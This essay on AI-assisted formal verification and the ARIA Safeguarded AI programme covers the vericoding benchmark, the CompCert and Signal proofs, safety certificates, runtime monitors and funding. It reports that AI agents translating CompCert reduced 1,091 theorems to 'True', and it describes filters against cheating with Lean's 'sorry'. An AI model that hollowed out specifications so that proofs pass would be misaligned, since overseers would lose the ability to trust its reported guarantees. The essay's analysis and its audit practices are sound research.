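The testers had another six weeks and failed to break in. The rebuilt quadcopter could do almost everything the original could, but it had only about 80% of the original's satellite navigation features.

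The programme's larger aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. In a later phase, researchers used seL4 to separate its critical software from less trusted programs. To simulate a successful break-in, the attackers started with control of an onboard Linux system that handled a camera. They could crash that system but could not use it to reach the flight controls.

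These results covered only attacks that exploit programming errors. The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access to it. A jammer could stop messages from reaching the quadcopter without violating any of the theorems, since the third theorem covers only messages that arrive. Fisher and colleagues listed other weaknesses that proofs about code don't address, including poor passwords, bad configuration and dishonest users.

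### What the vericoding benchmark measures

HACMS showed that verified software could be worth having, but specialists had to produce it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) measured how much of that work language models could do. "Vericoding" is the paper's term for having a model write a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification. The work came from MIT and the Beneficial AI Foundation, and Tegmark and Dougherty are among the co-authors.

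One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and to represent the sum of the two numbers. The model writes the function and its proof, and a proof checker examines them. If the checker rejects the file, the model receives the error messages and tries again, with up to five attempts in total for most tasks.

A task counts as solved when the checker accepts the file and a filter detects no known way of cheating, such as using Lean's placeholder "sorry", which lets a file compile with part of a proof missing.

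Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications and used the 10,868 that passed their quality checks. Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs), and 27% in Lean.

The languages require different amounts of detail. Dafny and Verus pass most of the logic to an automatic solver, and the programmer adds hints where the solver gets stuck. For the bank's transfer routine, a solver could prove without hints that *a* − *x* and *b* + *x* add up to *a* + *b*. In Lean, the author has to write the proof step by step, although commands can automate some of the steps. Solvers were improving long before language models could help. On the same machine, the best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 competition problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds.

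The three rates are not a fair comparison of the languages. More than 4,000 of the Lean tasks came from a collection with no Dafny or Verus versions, and some of those tasks require several functions that work together. The researchers also did little to optimise their prompts, and thought more examples might have improved the Verus prompt.

On a simpler task, where the program already exists and the model only has to get Dafny to accept it, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

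Most of the benchmark's tasks involve a single function, so even a perfect score would not show whether models can verify large programs. A few specifications also turned out to have trivial solutions, so a model could satisfy them without doing what their authors intended. But the benchmark gives machine-learning researchers a familiar way to compare systems, and at least one thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), uses it as a main test. The thesis pairs it with Dalek Bench, which tests whether models can complete and repair Lean proofs inside an existing project.

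### Larger projects in 2026

Lean had the lowest score in 2025, yet researchers chose it for several of the largest AI-assisted proofs of the following year. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops the language, describes one by Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore, who verified the part of the Move programming language that checks whether a program uses references to data safely. The 39,000-line development took 27 working days, roughly a quarter of the estimated five to six months without AI. Anthropic's Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies.

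Leo de Moura, who created Lean, gives another example. A general-purpose AI system with no special training in proof translated the compression library zlib from C into Lean and proved this theorem about its version:

for all data smaller than 1 GiB, and at every compression level: decompress(compress(data)) = data

This guarantee is valuable because it rules out silent corruption of a file. But a program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it, since the theorem does not require the compressed file to be smaller. People have to notice such gaps or cover them with ordinary tests.

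Some of the new proofs cover code that companies write for their own products. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes the verification of 16,700 lines of Rust for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The team, mostly from Microsoft, Google and the French institute Inria, used a tool that converts Rust into a mathematical description in Lean. AI agents wrote the proofs without human help. The agents also helped turn cryptographic standards into specifications, but experts still had to design and review them.

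In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) translated CompCert's verified core from Rocq, the proof language once called Coq, into Lean. One expert directed many AI agents and finished in about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents gave technical direction, and most of the others were about organising the work. The translation was much easier than creating CompCert because the agents could consult the complete Rocq proofs. It was also a larger project, since CompCert had grown from 42,000 lines to about 149,000.

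Before starting on most of the proofs, Wang and colleagues had separate agents compare the translated statements with the originals. The first audit found that the translating agents had mistakenly reduced 1,091 theorems to the single word "True". That statement is trivial to prove, so the checker would have accepted all of those proofs, and the finished project would have looked complete while guaranteeing very little.

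Wang and colleagues had proofs about the compiler, but no proof shows that the Lean and Rocq versions match. To check that their proofs were about the intended compiler, they relied on reviews and tests, including tests of 37.4 million inputs for which functions in both versions gave identical results.

They also produced the best evidence on how much work it takes to change verified software. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of active work to make the compiler's output run faster without losing the main correctness theorem. In Lean it completed 106 altered versions with all their proofs, and programs compiled with the best version took 11.7% less time to run than with the original CompCert. In Rocq it completed 40, and the best saved 2.3%. With only one attempt in each language, we can't tell whether Lean was responsible for the difference. In both languages, an agent re-verified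 dozens of changes in a day, though these were probably easier than the change that took the seL4 team a person-year.

### The Signal proof

Google DeepMind announced the most prominent result on 10 November 2026. Its researchers had used AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents, to verify the cryptographic core of the private messaging app Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use Signal's protocol. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the work took four weeks, and DeepMind called it the first formal verification, by any method, of an implementation of a protocol so widely used.

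Most proofs about software concern the code that a programmer writes. DeepMind instead verified a compiled binary, the instructions that a processor actually runs, which removes the need to trust the compiler. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the main steps:

1. The team set the scope and wrote instructions for agents with different jobs, such as drafting specifications or proving theorems.
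2. Agents wrote definitions in Lean of how an Arm processor's instructions, its memory and Linux processes behave.
3. People and agents wrote specifications for Signal's cryptography, and about 1.2 million lines of Lean for checking the reasoning behind the protocol.
4. Agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to show that the binary matches those specifications.
5. Agents flagged about 1% of the code for people to review.

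Human experts reviewed every specification, and Lean checked the proofs automatically. The properties include keeping earlier messages secret if an attacker temporarily takes control of a device, and restoring secrecy for later messages once the attacker loses control.

People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that state the requirements and describe the machine, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. That is only 0.4% of the total but three times the length of seL4's C code. An error in those lines could make the whole proof irrelevant.

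DeepMind tested for that danger by putting two bugs that Signal had already fixed back into a copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a failure to prove security, which might only mean that the agents stopped too soon. It also shows that the specifications were not trivial, since a theorem reduced to "True" would have held for the faulty code too. But two known bugs are a small sample, and the test provides little evidence about mistakes that nobody has thought of.

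The proof does not cover the rest of the Signal app, every phone, or a malicious version that copies messages before encrypting them. Libnanews reports that it also assumes the lowest-level cryptographic components are correct, representing each by a statement of what it should do. DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined, and earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation helped the company, according to The Indian Express.

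Users can find it hard to tell what a claim of verification covers. In early 2026, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* reported six vulnerabilities in software from Cryspen, a firm known for formal verification. According to the series, the two worst were in a library that part of Signal's code depends on. The series gives one side of a bitter dispute. A verification firm's library may also contain plenty of unverified code, so customers have good reason to ask which lines a proof covers.

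### How far the price has fallen

The reported costs are hard to compare because they measure different things.

| Project | Size | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 200,000 lines of proof | About 20 person-years |
| CompCert, first version | 42,000 lines, including the compiler | About three person-years |
| Move reference checker, 2026 | 39,000 lines | 27 working days |
| CompCert in Lean, 2026 | Translation of 149,000 lines | One expert for about six weeks, plus agents |
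| Signal, 2026 | About 6.5 million lines | Four weeks |

The "twenty years" spent on seL4, which Tom's Hardware contrasts with the Signal result, were person-years divided among a team, while DeepMind's four weeks are calendar time. Line counts don't measure difficulty either. At the seL4 team's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, the Signal proof would have taken 650 person-years, but no human team would have written such a long-winded proof.

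UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, citing Ars Technica, reports that DeepMind has not disclosed what the project cost. Running agents for a month could be too expensive for a small company. ARIA allows up to £200,000 in computing for each eight-week cycle, which suggests that it expects high costs.

Even so, the main effort has clearly shifted from proof to specification. The seL4 team spent four person-months on its specification and years on the proof, while DeepMind's researchers say that most of their effort went into specifications. They concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". That supports Goldhaber and Omohundro's view that the need for skilled labour was holding proof back. It also fits Dickson's forecast that AI would help more with proofs than with the models and requirements behind them.

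DeepMind's agents wrote one substantial model, of an Arm processor running Linux. It was a favourable case because engineers had designed the processor to follow written rules, and cryptographers had spent decades defining secrecy precisely. Nobody has comparable definitions for whether a general-purpose AI system is manipulating its user, and none of these projects proved anything about how such a system behaves. The agents that wrote the Signal proof are unverified. That does not matter for the proof, because Lean checks it, but it would matter if the agents controlled a power grid.

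Part of the agenda has nevertheless become easier for machine-learning researchers to assess, because proof now comes with benchmark scores and working software. Leading AI companies have researchers working on it. Two DeepMind researchers sit on the steering committee of CSLib, a shared Lean library for computer science, with Clark Barrett, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. This interest is consistent with researchers having stayed away because the work was hard to assess, but also with their having thought proof impractical until it became easier to produce. It extends to the verifier and to specifications for software, but much less to models of the physical world.

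Dalrymple cancelled the £18m machine-learning award because he expected frontier models to make much of it unnecessary. He seems to have been right about software, since general-purpose models did much of the proving in these projects. The award was also meant to pay for training controllers for physical equipment, which none of the projects did.

There is no evidence that ARIA funded any of this work. DeepMind ran the Signal project as its own research and charged Signal nothing. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) credits DARPA, the Chen Institute and LMSYS. The Beneficial AI Foundation is paying for Signal Shot, a separate attempt to verify Signal in Lean, according to Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*. Tegmark and other supporters of guaranteed safe AI did contribute, but through other institutions. ARIA's cybersecurity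 awards became public only 12 days before DeepMind's announcement, too late to have had much influence on it.

DeepMind's success makes those awards harder to justify by ARIA's own test of whether work would happen without its money. ARIA can reply that one company's demonstration does not secure everyone else's software. DeepMind has announced no verification product, and one of its researchers, Swarat Chaudhuri, told Wired that there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software.

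## Whether the physical world can be modelled well enough

DeepMind's agents modelled a processor that engineers had designed. A guarantee about a power grid has to allow for things nobody designed, such as the weather and the habits of people who charge electric cars. Dalrymple's original plan depended above all on modelling the physical world well enough to support such guarantees. Researchers in the programme have since proved properties of systems that behave partly at random, but these systems are tiny and exist only as equations.

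### Proofs about small systems

Alessandro Abate and Mirco Giacobbe each lead one of ARIA's theory projects. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025), which ARIA partly funded, includes the example of a gambler who wins £1 with probability 0.51, loses £1 with probability 0.49 and stops when the money runs out. A gambler who starts with £10 has a (49/51)¹⁰ chance of going broke, or about 67.0%. The paper's software searched for certificates that prove upper and lower limits on this chance. Using simple polynomials for the lower limit, it took nine seconds to prove that the chance is between 38.0% and 67.1%. More complicated polynomials raised the lower limit to 62.1% but took 88 seconds.

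The gambler's fortune has no maximum, so a program could not have checked every possible amount. Abate and colleagues also proved that limits as tight as anyone wants exist for a large class of requirements, including ones about what happens infinitely often. They acknowledge that finding very tight limits is often impractical.

ARIA also helped to pay for *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, the work on a pendulum that a small neural network swings up and balances. The model has two variables, the pendulum's angle and its speed. The certificate guarantees a chance of at least 90% that the pendulum reaches the target region without entering an unsafe one, and at least 90% that it then stays there. Together, these guarantees allow a failure rate of 20%, while Dalrymple's example of a specification allows 0.01%. The target region is also broad, covering every position above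 the horizontal at moderate speed. Each check took about 15 seconds on a laptop, and a certificate typically passed on the third or fourth check.

The same paper explains why a reasonable-looking model can give wrong answers. Earlier certificates of this kind treated time as a series of steps. Suppose a quantity shrinks continuously at a rate of half its current value per second. After one second, about 61% remains, but a model that removes half in a single one-second step leaves 50%. A proof about the stepped model therefore may not hold for the real system.

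Certificates work for much larger systems when the model is known exactly. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) trained neural networks as certificates for computer hardware and tested them on 194 standard problems. Within any time limit under five hours, the method solved on average 11% more problems than the leading commercial tool. These problems involve no probabilities, and the chip's design is the model. A factory can still make a faulty chip, but the engineers know what they meant it to do.

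Much of the programme's other theory is about the modelling language. It does not verify any system or provide evidence that anyone's models are accurate. *Contextful Arrows via Wreath Products* (2024), for example, uses category theory to generalise several existing constructions.

### From two variables to a grid

To check the pendulum's certificate, the software divides the range of each variable into 400 intervals, which makes 160,000 cells. Every additional variable multiplies the number of cells by 400. If the checking time grew in proportion, a third variable would raise it from 15 seconds to about 100 minutes, a fourth to four weeks, and a fifth to 30 years. Faster computers would help, as would using small cells only where the proof requires them. But the University of Oxford expects a net-zero British grid to have millions of additional devices, such as electric cars, heat pumps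 and home batteries.

Engineers would therefore have to simplify the grid, or prove things about its parts and combine the results. Combining results requires a much stricter limit on the probability of failure for each part than for the whole network. If a network has 1,000 parts and the failure of any one can cause harm, adding up the parts' limits gives a total of 1 in 10,000 only if they average 1 in 10 million.

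A clinical trial poses a different problem. Its design may have few variables, but the most important one, how patients respond to the drug, is what the trial is meant to find out. Some guarantees don't depend on knowing this. If doctors assign patients at random, statisticians can design a test that wrongly favours a useless drug no more than 2.5% of the time. But a guarantee that the drug will not harm anyone would, as Dickson objected, need a model of the human body.

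### What the application teams have built

In the accounts that ARIA and Oxford have given, HASH, the start-up working on pharmaceutical supply chains, has gone furthest towards practical use. ARIA reports that the company turned its interviews into a library of supply-chain processes and mathematical models of them. HASH also "identified and validated" the most promising applications. "Validated" seems to mean that people in the industry would find the applications useful, not that the models have been shown to predict when a medicine will arrive.

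Thomas Morstyn leads the Oxford team that wants to use multi-agent reinforcement learning for grid devices, with each device learning to make its own decisions while cooperating with the others. Morstyn blames the industry's reluctance to adopt such methods on the lack of rigorous safeguards. When the project began, his team planned to write safety specifications, a graded series of test problems and software for comparing controllers. These would be useful to anyone testing the approach later, even without ARIA's help.

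Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker lead Oxford's other team, which studies AI that analyses business processes. They planned to describe the processes as probabilistic models and check those models with PRISM, an established verification tool. Business processes may be easier to model than the grid, because companies write many of the rules themselves. Employees and customers don't always follow those rules, so the team still needs data on what people do.

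| Work | Model | Guarantee | Use in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler | One variable with no upper limit | Chance of ruin between 62.1% and 67.1% | None; a mathematical example |
| Pendulum | Two variables | At least 90% for reaching the target safely and 90% for staying there | None; a simulation |
| HASH, supply chains | Library and models written | None announced by ARIA | Building and testing with companies |
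| Oxford, grid devices | Specifications and test problems planned | An aim at the start | None announced at the start |
| Oxford, business processes | Probabilistic models planned | An aim at the start | None announced at the start |

Dalrymple's claim requires a model of a real system and guarantees about that same system. HASH has models of a real industry but no proofs about them, and the theorists have guarantees only about textbook examples.

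### Comparing a model with data

The obvious way to check a world model is to test it on records that the modellers did not use to build it. A model can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a hospital has two backup generators and wants the chance that both fail to be at most 1 in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence by testing the generators together, engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a double failure. If a model treats the generators as independent, each needs a failure rate of at most 1 in 100, which about 300 trials of each without a failure would support.

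The saving depends entirely on the assumption that the generators fail independently. If a flood disables both generators on one occasion in 1,000, the true risk of losing both is about 11 in 10,000. Testing the generators one at a time would never reveal this, however many trials the engineers ran, so they would discover it only by considering floods in advance or by experiencing one.

Records also describe how a system behaves under its existing controller. A new controller might run power lines closer to their limits or charge thousands of batteries at once, and the old data may contain nothing similar. A model can fit ten years of records well and still be wrong about the conditions the new controller creates.

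### Guarantees for a range of values

As the risk-level example showed, a proof can cover a whole range of values for an uncertain figure. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) developed a way to do this for systems with infinitely many states. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which a controller chooses actions and chance influences what happens next.) Neither author leads an ARIA theory project.

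In the main example, a controller tries to push an object from a position between 2 and 3 to at least 90. It can push by up to 0.6 at each step, while an unknown drift moves the object by anything from −1 to 1 and random noise of unknown strength also affects it. Without the noise, an object with a drift of −0.5 can still gain 0.1 a step and eventually reach the target. With a drift of −1, it loses at least 0.4 a step and no controller can succeed. The software tries to divide the possible values of drift and noise strength into those for which some controller reaches the target with at least 90% probability and those for which none can do better than 90%. It may leave some values undecided.

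Mallik and Žikelić treat each unknown as an extra system variable that never changes. This lets them reuse existing certificates, but every unknown makes the problem larger. Their guarantee also allows the controller to depend on the unknown values. That hardly matters in the example, because the controller can push as hard as possible. To hold the object still, it would need the value of the drift, which someone would have to measure first.

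A range covers only the unknowns that the modellers included. The proof holds for any steady drift between −1 and 1, but it does not account for a wall between the object and its target.

### Watching for violations

A monitor can detect that something is wrong even if nobody predicted the cause. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues built one that places imaginary bets against the certificate (*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, 2026). In one of their examples, a robot climbs a hill and is modelled as slipping back on a quarter of its steps.

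Suppose the monitor starts with £1 and always bets half its money. In the researchers' scoring, a slip then multiplies the money by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the model is right, the money stays the same on average:

1/4 × 1.375 + 3/4 × 0.875 = 1

The casino gambler argument then applies, so the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. If the monitor raises an alarm at £20, its false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, however long it runs. The money reaches £20 after about 32 steps if the robot really slips on half its steps, but after about 470 if it slips on 30% of them, even with the best bet.

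Giacobbe and colleagues tested several versions on simulated systems, with 50 runs for each fault. The version that gave most weight to earlier observations from similar conditions did best overall. When a building's heating became 12% less effective, that version raised the alarm in every run, typically after 732 observations. An 8% loss took 3,043 observations to detect. The versions that ignored the similarity of conditions missed both faults in every run.

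Other faults were harder to detect. In a system of tanks, the best version detected the stronger of two faults in 34 runs, typically after about 28,500 observations, or nearly three weeks at one observation a minute. It never detected the weaker one. When the researchers weakened another controller by 5%, the system violated its certificate at every step, but no version detected this in even half of the runs.

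The monitor is guaranteed to raise few false alarms, but it is guaranteed to detect a fault only if the fault is large enough and lasts long enough. It also checks only the quantities chosen for measurement, in conditions the system has encountered. A sudden failure may cause damage before the monitor has any evidence of it.

### Causes that nobody included

Britain's grid had such a failure on 9 August 2019. Lightning struck a power line, two large power stations and many small generators disconnected at almost the same time, and more than a million customers lost power. Engineers restored it within an hour. But some trains around London had software that shut them down when the grid's frequency fell too far, and some of those could not restart until a technician arrived, which left passengers stuck for hours.

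A careful model of power stations and lines would not have included the trains' software. Old records would not have helped, because the last comparable fall in frequency was in 2008, before those trains existed. A monitor would have detected the fall but would have had no basis for linking it to stranded passengers.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI partly answer this by setting limits on effects, whatever their causes. Grid operators, for example, keep enough power in reserve to cover a sudden loss of a certain size, whether lightning, a software fault or a fire causes it. A proof based on such a limit covers even causes that nobody has imagined, as long as their effects stay within it. In 2019 the combined loss was larger than the reserve. The operator could have kept more, but reserves cost money, and a larger reserve would not have corrected the trains' software.

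Measurement could therefore settle part of the dispute between Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds over cautious models. For a particular network, engineers could find out how cautious a model must be to cover what really happens, and whether a controller that cautious is still worth having.

### The missing demonstration

ARIA writes on its page about the theory and application teams that success depends on showing that the gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain". The second phase of applications would have tested this, but ARIA dropped that phase before anyone had run the demonstration. The claim that people can model a safety-critical domain well enough is therefore neither confirmed nor refuted. The gambler and pendulum examples don't test this claim, because their equations are correct by definition.

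A local electricity network would be a good place to settle the question, at least for systems of that kind. It has agreed physical limits, plenty of meters and an existing controller to compare with. Suppose an AI system managed car chargers and batteries at 20 substations for 150 days, which makes 3,000 substation-days, with ordinary protective equipment ready to cut in. Before the start, its developers would publish the world model, the specification and a certificate that the chance of an overload is at most 1 in 1,000 per substation per day. The results could then mean:

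| Substation-days with an overload | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | The limit holds, with 95% confidence |
| One to six | Undecided; the trial continues |
| Seven or more | The limit is wrong; a correct one would give this result less than 4% of the time |

These figures treat the days as independent, but a heatwave can affect all 20 substations at once. The organisers should therefore choose sites far apart and include every season. Testing Dalrymple's limit of 1 in 10,000 in the same way would take ten times as many substation-days.

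The system would also have to be useful. A reasonable requirement is that it deliver at least 10% more electricity to chargers than the existing controller does on the same network.

Independent engineers could test for causes that the modellers left out by building a copy of one substation and introducing 59 faults of their own choosing, without warning the developers. If the backup controller took over in time for all 59, the organisers could be 95% confident that the system would handle at least 95% of the faults such a team might devise.

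After any overload, investigators should check whether the published model allowed the events that led to it. If it did, the overload may have been bad luck or a sign that one of the model's probabilities was too low, and the count in the table would help investigators decide which. If the model had ruled those events out, a single overload would show that the model was wrong.

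## What happens to ideas when one programme director chooses

Suppose four reviewers score two research proposals out of ten. The first proposal gets a 6 from every reviewer, and the second gets 9, 3, 3 and 3. A funder that ranks proposals by average score picks the first, which averages 6 against the second's 4.5. A programme director who trusts the reviewer who gave the 9 picks the second.

Averaging reviewers' scores works better than following the highest one when the reviewers are all estimating the same thing and differ mainly by chance. If each score is typically 2 points off, the average of four independent scores is typically 1 point off, while the highest of the four overstates the proposal's quality by about 2 points on average. A director who always followed the highest score would fund many proposals that scored well only by chance.

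Trusting the supporter works better when they know something the other reviewers don't, or when a success would be worth far more than an ordinary result. Say the first proposal is certain to produce work worth £10m, while the second will produce work worth £100m if its supporter is right and nothing otherwise. The second is the better bet if its supporter has more than a 10% chance of being right. If success were worth only £20m, the chance would have to be above 50%. Either way, the director needs some ability to tell an informed supporter from a mistaken one.

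### The case for one judge and the case against

ARIA asks outside reviewers for advice, but its programme directors can overrule them. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025), Ilan Gur, then chief executive, told MPs about cases where a reviewer asked how ARIA could turn down the best person in the field. The director would answer that a post-doc's idea was much closer to what the programme needed, and fund the post-doc. A panel that gave weight to each applicant's record would probably have chosen differently.

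A director can also pick projects that need one another. If reviewers had scored Safeguarded AI's proposals one at a time, they could easily have funded the software tools and rejected the languages those tools depended on. Gur also thought the arrangement made decisions easier to explain, because he or one of ARIA's 16 directors would know exactly why the agency had made any given award.

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) reports that defenders of peer review value its resistance to corruption and political influence. Several reviewers are harder to lobby or befriend than one director, and their individual mistakes may cancel out, whereas a director's mistake affects the whole programme. If Dalrymple was wrong about which mathematics would help, all 22 theory projects shared that error, and a researcher with a better idea had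 no other panel to apply to.

ARIA protects itself against this by backing many directors with different ideas. If each of 16 programmes had an independent 10% chance of a major success, the agency would have an 81% chance of at least one. Matt Clifford, its chair at the time, told the same MPs that the success of any programme ARIA funds should be enough to justify the agency's existence, even if everything else fails. But this protects the agency much better than it protects any one field, because a breakthrough in plant biology would justify ARIA's existence without helping anyone who works on AI safety.

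Some reformers would share the discretion among more people. The Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* suggests giving reviewers a "golden ticket", which guarantees funding for a proposal even if the other reviewers disagree. In the illustration, the reviewer who gave the 9 could use one to get the second proposal funded. It also suggests that agencies experiment with funding proposals that get both high and low scores. IFP, an American think-tank, also recommends golden tickets, as well as more power for talented programme officers to choose proposals.

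### What studies of reviewers and directors found

For an experiment published in 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading American medical school. They randomly assigned 142 researchers to score 15 of the 150 proposals each. Highly novel proposals got systematically lower scores. The experiment did not measure how the projects turned out, so it does not show that the reviewers were wrong, since more of the novel projects might have failed.

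Reviewers in the experiment also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own speciality. This complicates the argument about legibility, because if reviewers mark down what they find hard to judge, they should have been harsher on unfamiliar subjects. But all of them were judging medical research. A diabetes specialist is much closer to immunology than a machine-learning researcher is to category theory, so the experiment provides little evidence about how reviewers score subjects that far from their own.

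It is also unclear how well review scores predict results. Goldstein and Kearney describe three studies of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The first found that scores explained some of the variation in publications and citations over nearly 30 years. The second reanalysed the same data and found that scores did so only among the highest-scoring grants. The third, of grants from one of the institutes, found no link after allowing for grant size.

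Goldstein and Kearney's study is the first to measure how programme directors use their discretion. They studied ARPA-E, which Gur had helped to set up as the US energy department's version of DARPA. ARPA-E collects outside reviews of every full proposal, but its directors decide which to recommend, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. Goldstein and Kearney could therefore compare the directors' choices with what the agency would have funded if it had followed the reviewers' scores.

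The researchers analysed 1,216 proposals to ARPA-E from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency funded 31%. Each proposal had three reviews on average, with scores on a five-point scale. In a programme on batteries for electric cars, ARPA-E funded nine of 74 proposals, so the researchers called a winner "promoted" if its score was outside the top nine. They set the cutoff for every other programme in the same way, using the number of proposals funded.

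Of 165 completed projects, which cost $393m, 55% were promoted by this measure. If directors had ignored scores, about 69% would have been, so they often overruled the reviewers but did take scores into account. Each extra point in a proposal's average score was associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of funding. If ARPA-E had ranked proposals strictly by average score, the increase would have been 47 percentage points.

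Among proposals with the same average score, the directors were also more likely to fund those whose scores were more widely spread. A higher top score raised a proposal's chances, while a lower bottom score made no measurable difference once the researchers controlled for the top score. The finding about spread was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, but the preference for a high top score held up.

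Promoted projects did about as well as the others on early measures. Three-quarters of completed projects had produced a publication, a patent application or some commercial step, such as private investment. This is fairly weak evidence in favour of discretion. With about 91 promoted projects and 74 others, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is around 13 percentage points, so a real difference of ten points could easily go unnoticed. Nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down would have achieved, so the most important comparison is also missing. Kearney discloses that he works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

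### How far the findings apply to proof-based safety

Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney argued in 2019 that the ARPA model suits only research that has a mission, involves a young technology with a lot of room to improve, and takes place in a system that is failing to turn good ideas into products. Proof-based AI safety arguably met the second and third conditions in 2024, but the first is harder to apply to ARIA. According to Hansard's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (2021), Azoulay was one of three witnesses who spoke to MPs about the bill to create the agency, and Stephen Flynn, a Scottish National Party MP, asked all three whether it was good or bad that ARIA had no mission.

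Gur answered four years later that a broad mandate had attracted people with bold visions of their own. DARPA's directors work for an agency whose purpose is defence, and ARPA-E's work for one whose purpose is better energy technology. ARIA's directors choose their programme's goal as well as how to pursue it. So when Dalrymple and Ammann revised the thesis, they also changed the goal by which anyone would judge the programme, and ARIA had no fixed purpose in AI safety to hold them to.

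ARPA-E's battery programme also had targets that any engineer could check. The goal was batteries that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when the usual cost was $800 to $1,200. If a director backed a bad project, both the director and outsiders would find out fairly soon. Safeguarded AI's theory call had no numerical target like these. The ARPA-E findings are therefore a better guide to Safeguarded AI's cybersecurity awards, which produce software that people can test by attacking it, than to its mathematics.

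*Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) compares review before the work, as for a grant, with review afterwards, as for a journal. Suppose a researcher thinks a surprising claim is 80% likely to be true and the rest of her field puts it at 10%. Reviewers of her grant proposal expect the project to fail, which makes it harder for her to get funding. But she sees an 80% chance of a result that will surprise the journal's reviewers, so journal review encourages her to take the risk.

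A programme director who shares a researcher's belief can fund her work even if the rest of the field doubts it. This helps if she is right, but if the field is right, the director has paid for work that will probably fail, and only a later review will reveal the failure. A proof checker and a team of attackers can review a verified program within weeks. A new modelling language may take years to assess, and by then the director will probably have left.

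### From hiring to awards

At ARIA, the choice of director has decided most of what happens afterwards. The later approval stages changed programmes in the first group, which included Dalrymple, but all eight directors ended up with one. Clifford told MPs that his biggest worry had been that only four would. Gur expected to turn down one or more programmes from the second group, at least at first.

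ARIA looks for directors with technical depth, independence of thought and a willingness to adapt. It told its second group of directors to develop at least one other idea before pursuing the one they arrived with. Gur mentioned this rule only in connection with that group, so it may not have applied to Dalrymple, who arrived with a plan.

The director then writes the thesis, which largely determines who can win funding. Gur said that ARIA considers a proposal excellent if it fits the programme's thesis and its theory of how change will come about. This can help an unknown researcher whose idea fits, as it helped the post-doc, but somebody with a strong record and a rival approach to AI guarantees has little chance, however good the work. ARIA invites public comments on each thesis before a programme starts, which is the best opportunity for such a person to object.

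Applicants escaped the judgement of mainstream machine-learning reviewers, but they still had to make their work legible to somebody. The judges changed from stage to stage:

| Stage | Who judges | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | ARIA's leaders and interviewers | Technical depth, independence and adaptability |
| Approval of programmes and major awards | Chief executive | A thesis and choices that the chief executive can defend |
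| Awards | Programme director, with advice from reviewers | Fit with the thesis |
| Quarterly checks | Programme director | Whether a team is still on track to help the programme |
| After the programme | Other funders, companies and users | A reason to take over the work |
| At any time | MPs, peers and the sponsoring department | Benefits to the UK, and reasons that non-specialists can follow |

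The stage after the programme may be the hardest for theorists. Clifford told MPs that if a programme still depends on ARIA after three to five years because nobody else wants to pick it up, it has failed. Some of the funders who might pick it up prefer experiments or want a working system to test. A director with discretion can protect an idea that outsiders find hard to evaluate for a few years, but its supporters have to use that time to produce something other people can judge.

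### The theory awards

Dalrymple's first awards, for theory, are the clearest case of a programme director using his discretion to fund work that a conventional panel might have rejected. Supporters of the ARPA model would predict this.

The awards do not show whether he chose well among the theorists. To find that out, someone would have to compare the projects he funded with those he turned down, and see how often he overruled the reviewers. ARPA-E allowed Goldstein and Kearney to do this on its premises and take away only anonymous data. ARIA could make the same arrangement for all its programmes without naming unsuccessful applicants.

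By September 2025 ARIA was already explaining the programme through its uses. When MPs asked about AI assurance, Gur described a project involving the University of Birmingham and the drug company AstraZeneca. It aims to let AI control the manufacture of medicines where companies can't automate the process because they don't know how the controls would affect the drug. He mentioned the mathematicians, but not the languages they were designing. His choice was sensible, because an MP can judge a manufacturing problem much more easily than a mathematical concept such as a monad. It also illustrates the pressure on a director to have such examples ready.

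### The cancellation

The £18m machine-learning award ended after a few conversations among four people. Dalrymple later praised ARIA for letting directors change direction "before the picture is complete". A funder with a standing panel would more likely have let the competition run and read the proposals before deciding. It might have wasted money on a team that newer models would soon overtake, but it would also have considered the applicants' views on that risk.

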